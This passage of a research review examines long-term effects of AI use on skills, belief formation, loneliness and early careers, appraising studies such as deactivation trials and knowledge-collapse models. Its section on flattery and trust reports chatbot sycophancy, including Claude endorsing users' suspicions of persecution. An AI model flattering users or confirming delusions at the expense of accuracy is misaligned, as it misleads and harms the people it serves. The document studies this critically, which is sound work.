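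Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest beforehand. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped with several of these problems, but the study did not include one.

In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. So if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one would expect them to find adenomas in more than 28.4% of patients when the AI was on. They found them in 25.3%. The doctors may have become too inattentive for the AI to make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the average number found per examination hardly changed. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical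 reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

Two longer studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the final rate was no better than the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

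Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise, so the Norwegian study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre where half the rooms had AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve and weaker ones stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system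 on its team. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, but it seems unlikely that doctors with AI overlooked half of all cancers. The researchers had matched the patients rather than randomised them, so sicker patients may have been examined without AI.

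Trained doctors seem unlikely to suffer a large, lasting loss of skill after a few years of part-time AI use, but a small or temporary loss is quite possible. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether AI keeps beginners from gaining skills, because even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have left much of their flying to automation for decades, so they provide the best older evidence of how it affects skills over a working life. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires,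 such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

Pilots' manual control skills do fade somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator (*Flying the Needles*, 2016). Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Neither study tested pilots before they began using automation, so both rely on comparisons between pilots or between tasks.

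A skill that pilots seldom use can still be vital. In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Investigators recommended more training in manual flying.

If chatbots affect people as autopilots affect pilots, reasoning may suffer more than well-practiced routines, and much of what people use chatbots for is reasoning. But pilots first learned to fly by hand, and regulators require regular tests of their skills. A student who uses AI for every essay has neither safeguard. The evidence from aviation may therefore be a reasonable guide for experienced professionals whose employers continue to test them, but underestimate the harm to people who start with AI.

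### From minutes to years

In one respect, the trials that measured learning need little extrapolation to the long term, because a programmer who did not learn Trio during the trial still will not know it a year later unless she learns it some other way. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025) found that undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse than others on a surprise test 45 days later, so at least some of the lost learning persists for weeks. How much people miss over several years depends on how often AI replaces their practice and whether anyone makes them catch up. Even trials in real classrooms are much shorter than that. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes one in Sierra Leone that gave pupils AI in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks.

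Losses that appear minutes after the AI is gone are much harder to project. They might vanish overnight or build up with every session. Even a real yearly loss need not continue at the same rate, as a simple model shows. Suppose people forget a share $d$ of a skill each year, and a full year's practice adds back exactly what an expert forgets, so that an expert stays at level 1. If AI takes over a share $a$ of the practice, the expert's skill after $t$ years is

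$$s_t = 1 - a\left(1 - (1-d)^t\right).$$

With $d = 0.2$ and $a = 0.5$, skill falls to 0.90 after one year, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten, and never goes below 0.5. A researcher who extended the first year's loss in a straight line would predict that the expert had no skill left after ten years. The loss could be larger than the model predicts if AI takes over more of the practice each year as it improves, or if people who miss an early skill can't learn the later ones that depend on it. It would be smaller if people get practice from working alongside AI.

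Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' usage records mostly show people using expertise they already have. The records do not show whether users are becoming able to do the work alone. Fan concludes that existing data cannot settle whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population.

A failure to gain skills would be especially easy to overlook. In the model above, a beginner who starts at zero and leaves half the practice to AI reaches 0.45 after ten years, compared with 0.89 for a beginner who does all of it. Both improve every year, so a study that checked only for falling scores would miss the gap between them.

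## Does relying on AI change how people form beliefs?

An accountant who has forgotten a tax rule can ask a chatbot, but then has to take the answer on trust. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, or relying on another source for beliefs that one does not, or can no longer, check. People now consult chatbots about health, money, politics and each other, so this dependence may grow over the years. Experiments show that a single conversation with a chatbot can change what someone believes, sometimes for the better, but there is very little evidence on the effects of thousands of conversations.

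### When it is reasonable to depend on others

Everyone depends on other people for most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) gave the example of his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer. He did not have the evidence himself, but he had good reasons to think that other people had good reasons to believe it.

Hardwig argued that a belief taken from an expert can be rational even if the believer could not understand the evidence for it. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and some subjects take years of training. People who worked everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who listened to experts. A patient can check her doctor's advice by asking other doctors, but then she depends on them instead.

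The same reasoning applies to AI when its answers are more reliable than the user's own judgment. Someone who asks a good chatbot whether two medicines are safe together is more likely to get the right answer than someone who guesses. So a study that only counted how often people rely on AI would not show whether relying on it left them worse off.

Dependence does harm when people trust a source regardless of how accurate it is. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants were told it came from a bank with an interest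 in their choice.

Depending on AI is also riskier when people lose the means to check its answers. They may lose a skill, as in the accountant's case, or lose access to the books, newspapers and colleagues they once compared answers with.

Finally, many people may share one source's errors. Suppose 1,000 people ask 1,000 different advisers the same question, and each adviser is independently wrong 5% of the time. About 50 people get a wrong answer, and the others can correct them. If everyone instead asks the same chatbot, which is also wrong 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 get a wrong answer. The average person is wrong equally often in both cases, so a study that measured only individual accuracy would find no difference.

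### Flattery and trust

People may stop checking a source that is usually right. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 98% of the time and a user checks one answer a week. She has a 35% chance of finding no mistakes in a year, and might sensibly decide that checking is a waste of time. But 98% is an average over all subjects, and if she later asks about one the chatbot handles badly, she will no longer be looking for mistakes.

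People may also trust a chatbot because it agrees with them. AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Developers accidentally encourage it when they train models on people's ratings, since people often prefer answers that support their views.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to repair the conflict, than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which might explain why people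 were less willing to repair the conflict.

If people keep returning to a chatbot that agrees with them, the effect could accumulate. But the experiments measured only people's intentions immediately after a conversation. Over several months, people might instead get tired of the praise or learn to discount it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such problems arise in ordinary use. The researchers had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgements or take over personal decisions. For beliefs, they rated the potential as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

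About one Claude conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate cases were more common, and their frequency depended heavily on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Claude seldom invented things outright. More often it endorsed users' existing suspicions, including that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Anthropic says AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

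The figure of one in 1,300 is a share of conversations, not of people. If every user had three conversations a day and the severe ones were spread evenly, more than half of users would have at least one severe conversation within a year. The severe ones are probably concentrated among a much smaller number of people who have them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues could not check this because they analysed each conversation separately to protect users' privacy.

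Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because people seldom know they have been misled. Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice, such as by sending a message it had drafted, and showed signs of regretting it. A company that trained its models on these ratings would therefore get some warning about bad advice but very little about false beliefs.

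### Is dependence growing?

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose partly because people talked more about personal matters, but it also rose within the riskiest subjects.

The rise could have happened without individual users becoming more dependent. Different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Users may have complained less about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so other problems made up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, so the releases are unlikely to fully explain it.

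In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same 589 students and young professionals three times, two weeks apart, so they followed them for only four weeks. Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to save mental effort. Zhu and colleagues call it dependent when people let AI do the core thinking and accept its answer, and autonomous when they use AI's suggestions as a starting point for their own thinking. Many people do both, and how much they did one was almost unrelated to how much they did the other (a correlation of 0.08). The table shows how strongly each type was correlated with how people later described themselves.

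| What people reported in a later wave | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes work faster and easier | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Can do similar tasks without AI | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Can produce original ideas | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Think carefully about information | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| Can reach their own conclusions | −0.30 | 0.14 |

Both groups of habits were associated with the same immediate benefit, so users may not notice from day to day that one is worse for them. But the study does not show that dependent offloading weakened anyone's judgement, because Zhu and colleagues asked each question in only one wave and could not measure change. People who already doubted their judgement may have been more inclined to offload in this way. The outcomes are also all self-perceptions, so a confident person with poor judgement would score well.

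Adults who use chatbots learned to judge information before chatbots existed, but young children are still learning whom to believe. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University in which Kim Astor and colleagues gave 21 questions to 70 children aged six and eight. For each question, the child could ask a parent, who waited in a nearby room with a phone, or ChatGPT, which answered aloud from a tablet.

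The children took about two-thirds of the factual questions to ChatGPT, along with about 70% of the questions about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing. They mostly asked the parent about their own lives, and eight-year-olds did so more than six-year-olds. Most of the children (82%) said that the AI could make mistakes, so they were not simply naive about the technology.

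The children had chatted with ChatGPT for five minutes beforehand, and some may have chosen it because it was new. All came from one Swedish university city. Children elsewhere have shown more caution about health. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student project with 125 American children aged 7 to 14, the children preferred a grown-up to a chatbot in 60% of choices and a doctor to a chatbot in 98%. Neither study followed the children to see whether they came to understand other people differently. Astor and colleagues raise this possibility because children learn the concepts they use to think about other people partly from whoever explains those concepts.

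### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants explained their theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed among people who talked to the chatbot about something else. The reduction was just as large two months later.

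Facts may have worked better on conspiracy theorists than people had often assumed because the chatbot could answer each person's particular evidence patiently and in detail. For someone whose friends all share a false belief, a chatbot may be the only source of contrary evidence they will listen to.

This is stronger evidence than most findings on harm, since the researchers assigned people at random and tested them again after two months. But they also told the chatbot which side to argue. Greubel and colleagues found that a chatbot could steer people towards the worse fund as well as the better one, so a persuasive chatbot improves beliefs only if it is accurate and will disagree with its user. A false belief acquired from a chatbot might also last for months.

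### What if fewer people add to shared knowledge?

Even if AI gives every user good advice, it could slowly reduce what a society knows. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model mathematically how this might happen. The Stone Center's summary of their work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), uses investing as an example. To invest well, people need general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds. They also need to know their own situation, including how much risk they can tolerate and when they will want the money.

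The model assumes that each kind of knowledge is more useful when combined with the other, and that people acquire both at once. Someone who reads up on pensions to plan her own retirement also learns things that are useful to other people, and some of what she learns reaches them. She has no reason to consider this benefit when she decides how much to read. If an AI agent tells her what to do with her own money, she reads less and passes on less.

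A simplified version shows how a collapse could follow. Let $G_t$ be the stock of general knowledge in year $t$. A share $d$ of it goes out of date each year, and without AI people's efforts would add a share $r$. If AI replaces a share $a$ of those efforts, then

$$G_{t+1} = G_t\left(1 - d + r(1-a)\right).$$

With $d = 4\%$ and $r = 8\%$, general knowledge grows by 4% a year without AI, stops growing when AI replaces half of people's efforts, and shrinks by 2% a year when AI replaces three-quarters. The additions are proportional to $G_t$ because learning about one's own situation is less worthwhile when there is little general knowledge to combine it with. As general knowledge shrinks, people therefore add less to it, and it eventually dwindles to nothing.

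Such a decline could be hard to notice. Suppose AI immediately makes people's decisions 30% better, but general knowledge and the quality of decisions then both fall by 2% a year. It would take 13 years for decisions to become as bad as they were before AI, so a five-year study would find only a benefit.

In the full model, general knowledge collapses if AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own efforts in response. People in the model are best off with an intermediate level of AI accuracy, and they always benefit from better ways of pooling human knowledge. The Stone Center concludes that governments might need to suspend agentic AI until general knowledge recovers, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy.

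That remedy is drastic, and nobody has observed the collapse it is meant to prevent. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical generations that do not overlap. In real societies, older people keep knowledge and pass it on, and Robbins argues that including them would change the main results. Societies also pay scientists, teachers and journalists to produce and spread general knowledge, so that knowledge does not depend only on what people learn for their own purposes. If AI systems add to general knowledge themselves, it could grow even while most people learn less. The model is most convincing for practical know-how that people have shared without being paid.

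There is some evidence that people are sharing less knowledge publicly. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and answers that anyone can read. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimate that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Programmers may well have got better answers from ChatGPT, but other people could not read them.

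Views could also become more alike. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* argues that language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data, so people who rely on them would come across fewer unusual ideas. In a short story experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found that readers rated stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were more similar to one another. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled AI learning from people's beliefs and people then learning from AI. In their model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

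Researchers can test many claims about dependence by following individuals over time. They can plant errors in a chatbot's answers and see whether the same people catch fewer of them each year. They can also track whether people who use sycophantic chatbots become harder to persuade. To test claims about shared knowledge, researchers need data on whole populations, because variety is a property of a group and people who never use AI also lose out if others stop sharing what they know. Researchers could use repeated cross-sections, asking a new sample of people the same open questions every year and measuring how varied the answers are and how many people make the same mistake.

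## Does using AI for company make people lonelier over time?

Programmers who ask ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow miss an exchange with other programmers. People may likewise miss contact with family and friends when they ask a chatbot for a recipe instead of calling their mother, or tell it about a bad day instead of telling a friend. If so, AI could gradually make people lonelier. It could also make them less lonely, since a chatbot is available at any hour and keeps responding for as long as they want to talk.

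A companion AI is any chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI this way in the past year, and 4% of all those surveyed did so daily. Most of the 33% had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

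Trials that gave people a chatbot to talk to for a few weeks have mostly found little effect on their social lives. But when researchers paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, the users became slightly less lonely. A year-long panel also found some sign that people felt more isolated after they began talking to chatbots more.

### Comfort and displacement

The researcher Julian De Freitas built a friendly chatbot and talked to it for 15 minutes a day. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that it made him feel better and seemed to understand him. He and his colleagues then ran five experiments on whether such chatbots reduce loneliness. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites evidence that they reduce it at least temporarily, particularly when users feel heard. A chatbot might also help for longer if a shy person uses it to rehearse a difficult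 conversation and then has that conversation.

AI can displace human contact in two ways. Someone who spends an hour with a chatbot has an hour less for other people. She may also stop asking people for help and lose the conversation that usually comes with it, even if she doesn't want company from AI. But if AI helps her finish her work sooner, she may have more time for friends.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same person. A chatbot might cheer her up every evening while she gradually stops calling anyone. Stanford researchers Yutong Zhang and Dora Zhao, who studied users of companion chatbots, suspect something like this. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang compares AI companionship to a snack that relieves loneliness briefly without meeting people's long-term needs.

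It is hard to tell whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people are more likely to seek them out. Suppose that half of 2,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely ones use a chatbot for company, compared with 20% of the others. If one in ten of the lonely users stops being lonely because of the chatbot, and it makes no one lonelier, 60% of users are still lonely, compared with 43% of non-users. So the children in Common Sense Media's survey who use AI daily could be lonelier than the others even if chatbots help them.

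Even a panel study does not fully solve this, since someone whose friends are moving away may both get lonelier and start talking to a chatbot. A panel study can also make chatbots look more helpful than they are, because people who turn to one when they feel at their worst will often feel better a few months later whatever they do.

### What happened to people who chose to use chatbots

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that in each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so not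 all of these users were looking for company.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that those who increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey wave. However, they measured isolation with a single question. On their broader measure of how connected people felt to others, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected.

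One possible reason is that the broader measure is more stable, so it may take longer than four months to change. Another is that the result for the single question arose by chance, which is a real risk in an exploratory analysis like this. Folk and Dunn urge caution. Their evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than their evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because the first pattern appeared on both measures.

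The researchers also asked about events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner. A breakup tended to reduce people's sense of connection but did not lead to more chatbot use, so breakups probably do not explain the pattern. Slower changes, such as friends drifting away, might still explain it. Only 979 people completed all four waves, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

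For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 of its own Claude users in March and 624 of them again six months later, in September. The researchers could match the answers to records of how much each person used Claude. Time spent with Claude, the number of conversations and how long people had been using it showed almost no relationship with well-being, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being.

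How people used AI was more closely related to how they felt. In *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), people who said they used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, reported better relationships (a correlation of 0.29) and greater life satisfaction (0.17). Deliberate use therefore accounts for only about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction. People who feel in control of their lives may also be more likely to say they are in control of their AI use, so the correlations do not show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone happier.

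The lack of a relationship with time spent makes a large harm from heavy use less likely, but a smaller one could be hidden. If happier people use Claude more for work and Claude makes heavy users slightly lonelier, the two effects could cancel out. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and also found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Personality and the size of people's social networks were among the factors that did.

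Anthropic's panel also had no comparison group of non-users, and only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. People who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic: cómo se usa la IA importa más que cuánto* (2026). If some of them cut down because they thought Claude was bad for them, the second survey missed some of the people most likely to report harm. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and its researchers wrote their own questions instead of using established scales.

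Scores for relationships and life satisfaction did not change significantly over the six months. When the researchers asked about relationships, 48% of people said AI had made no difference, 8% said they had used it to prepare for difficult conversations, and 4% said it had replaced some human contact.

One score, people's confidence in their own capabilities, did fall, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27. Changes in Claude use did not explain the fall. If anything, people who used Claude more felt slightly more capable. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which might make them feel less competent for a while. To test this explanation, researchers would need to survey non-users of the same age in the same months. Anthropic is preparing a study of young people that will include non-users.

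HuffPost Greece reports that people who said they had lost a skill since they started using AI rated their relationships lower, but not their capabilities. Anthropic's researchers suggest that many people now count what they can do with AI as part of their own ability. If so, surveys about how capable people feel will be a poor measure of how well they perform without AI.

### Giving people a chatbot to talk to

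Randomised trials assign people to use chatbots, so lonely people choosing to use them doesn't skew the results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 Americans to either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health, loneliness or relationships.

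Guingrich and Graziano found a hint that Replika affected some people more than others. Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who did said it had a greater effect on their relationships. But the researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, so these participants may differ in other ways that explain the result.

With about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. By the sample size formula used earlier, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take nearly 1,600 people per group, or fewer if loneliness were also measured beforehand. So the null result makes a large average effect within three weeks unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

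*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots over four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano cite it as evidence that people can become attached to chatbots. The trial could compare different ways of using a chatbot, but it had no group without one, so it could not show whether people would have been better off not using a chatbot at all.

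The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most informative about attachment. They identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this direction to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

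At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. People with the warmer versions were also sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people continue to want something they enjoy less and less. The comparison seems a little strong, because most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something ends.

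People became most attached to moderately warm versions, because very warm ones put them off. Commercial chatbots are getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Developers who choose between versions by asking which one people prefer in a first conversation will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

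Four weeks of conversations with a chatbot produced no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. The study had over 3,500 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between daily and one-off users, so this null result is more informative than Replika's. It is also evidence against chatbots relieving loneliness for long. However, participants spent at most three and a half hours with the chatbot in total, and many already used AI in their own time.

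### Problematic AI use a year later

Suh and colleagues followed up with people from an earlier trial to see who had developed problematic AI use, which they define as use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of a person's life. Signs include being preoccupied with a chatbot, hiding how much one uses it and losing sleep because of it. Heavy use alone does not qualify, so a programmer who works with AI all day but doesn't think about it after work would not meet the definition.

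In the original 2024 trial, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on AI.

A year later, 114 of the participants answered a new survey. Those who had been more motivated to use AI scored higher on problematic use, whether their motive was to escape their problems, relieve loneliness, have fun or get things done. What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. People who turned to AI to manage their feelings had the most problems.

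Suh and colleagues plausibly suggest that companies could use these motives as an early warning. But part of the link may come from the scale used to measure problematic use. That scale, adapted from one for ChatGPT, counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem. Someone who uses AI to manage her feelings will therefore tend to score higher even if it does her no harm. The researchers also measured problematic use only at the end of the study, so they cannot tell whether it had increased.

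### Two weeks without AI

People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, which makes it harder to test the effect of giving them one. Researchers can instead run a deactivation experiment, a randomised trial in which existing users give up a technology for a set period. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

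Researchers assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices. Few participants used AI mainly for company. Most (84%) used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations participants shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

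During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI than in the control group. That would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The group without AI also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. But only 8% of those who described changes in their social lives mentioned this, and 42% reported little or no change. In a further analysis, people who were socialising more and enjoying it more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits the displacement explanation, but less lonely people may find it easier to enjoy company.

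Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that had gone without AI was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they had not when the experiment ended. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but usage records showed no clear difference. If they had gone back to using ChatGPT as before, some other change must have lasted, such as a habit of asking colleagues.

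The result is fragile in several ways:

- Participants knew whether they had given up AI. If they expected to become more sociable, they might have made more effort to see people or described their social lives more favourably.
- Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. When a trial is too small for the true effect, the results that reach significance tend to exaggerate it. They also changed their main statistical method after registering their plan, although the planned type of analysis gave a similar estimate.
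- Only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the group without AI. This probably does not explain the whole effect. The extra people who left the control group would have had to become less lonely by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed.
- Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would miss it most, including some who depend on it for company, probably refused.

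The effect was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, which is what one would expect if AI gradually replaced contact with other people. But Zhao and colleagues could not control when people opened their accounts, and early users may have been different from the start, for example by working alone at a computer more often.

The effect did not depend on how much time people spent with AI each day. If loneliness depended on total time spent with AI, both daily time and years of use should matter. A better explanation might be that AI becomes part of people's routines, so that after a few years even a light user no longer thinks of asking a colleague. However, people reported their own daily time and may have estimated it badly.

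### Why the results differ, and what longer studies would show

The trials tested different changes in AI use. Guingrich and Graziano, and Kirk and colleagues, added a few minutes of conversation a day, which most people can fit in without seeing less of their friends. Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people already used for many everyday tasks, so it had had time to replace some of their contact with others. Adding a companion for three weeks could therefore have no effect even if relying on an assistant for three years does.

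The difference might also have little to do with AI, since people may socialise more whenever they give up something that keeps them at a screen. The panels may mainly show that people who are becoming lonelier turn to chatbots. For now, a small displacement effect from everyday use seems slightly more likely than none, mostly because of the deactivation trial. There is much less reason to think that a few weeks with a companion chatbot makes the average person lonelier.

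Each explanation predicts something different if researchers follow people for longer:

| Explanation | Users compared with similar non-users over several years | New trials in which users give up AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces more and more contact | Users become steadily lonelier | The effect is larger after more years of use |
| AI replaces a little contact, then stops | Users become slightly lonelier at first, then no more | The effect is the same after two years or ten |
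| Lonely people seek out AI | Users were already lonelier before they started | Little or no effect |
| Any break from a screen helps | No difference due to AI | Giving up video streaming helps as much |
| AI comforts people | Users become less lonely | People become lonelier without AI |

A two-week trial cannot separate the first two explanations. In Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys, the gap in the number of people participants saw widened by 0.014 standard deviations a day. At that rate, it would reach about five standard deviations after a year, which is implausibly large. The gap must level off at some point, but nobody knows when.

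Researchers could repeat the deactivation trial with the same people every few years. If giving up AI reduced loneliness less each time, that could mean the lost contact had become harder to recover. Someone who gives up ChatGPT today can ask colleagues who are still used to answering questions. In ten years, those colleagues may be out of the habit or may tell her to ask the AI, so giving it up would do little for her loneliness. To check for this, researchers would also have to record how often people ask each other for help, including people who never use AI.

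## How do AI's effects on careers and wages unfold?

If people ask a chatbot instead of a junior colleague, their employer may eventually decide that it needs fewer juniors. If 15% of its staff leave every year anyway, it can shrink quite quickly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The first people to lose out are then those looking for their first job, who do not appear in layoff counts.

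American payroll records show a clear fall in the number of young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI, but little change in total employment. Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to AI. In Denmark, researchers have found almost no effect on the earnings of people who use chatbots. Some effects on careers would take a decade or more to appear.

### Why total employment can hide the change

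Suppose a profession hires 1,000 people a year and each stays for 40 years, so it has 40,000 members. Then hiring falls by 20% and never recovers.

| Years after hiring falls | All members | Members with under 5 years' experience | Members with 10 to 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5% | −4% | 0% |
| 5 | −2.5% | −20% | 0% |
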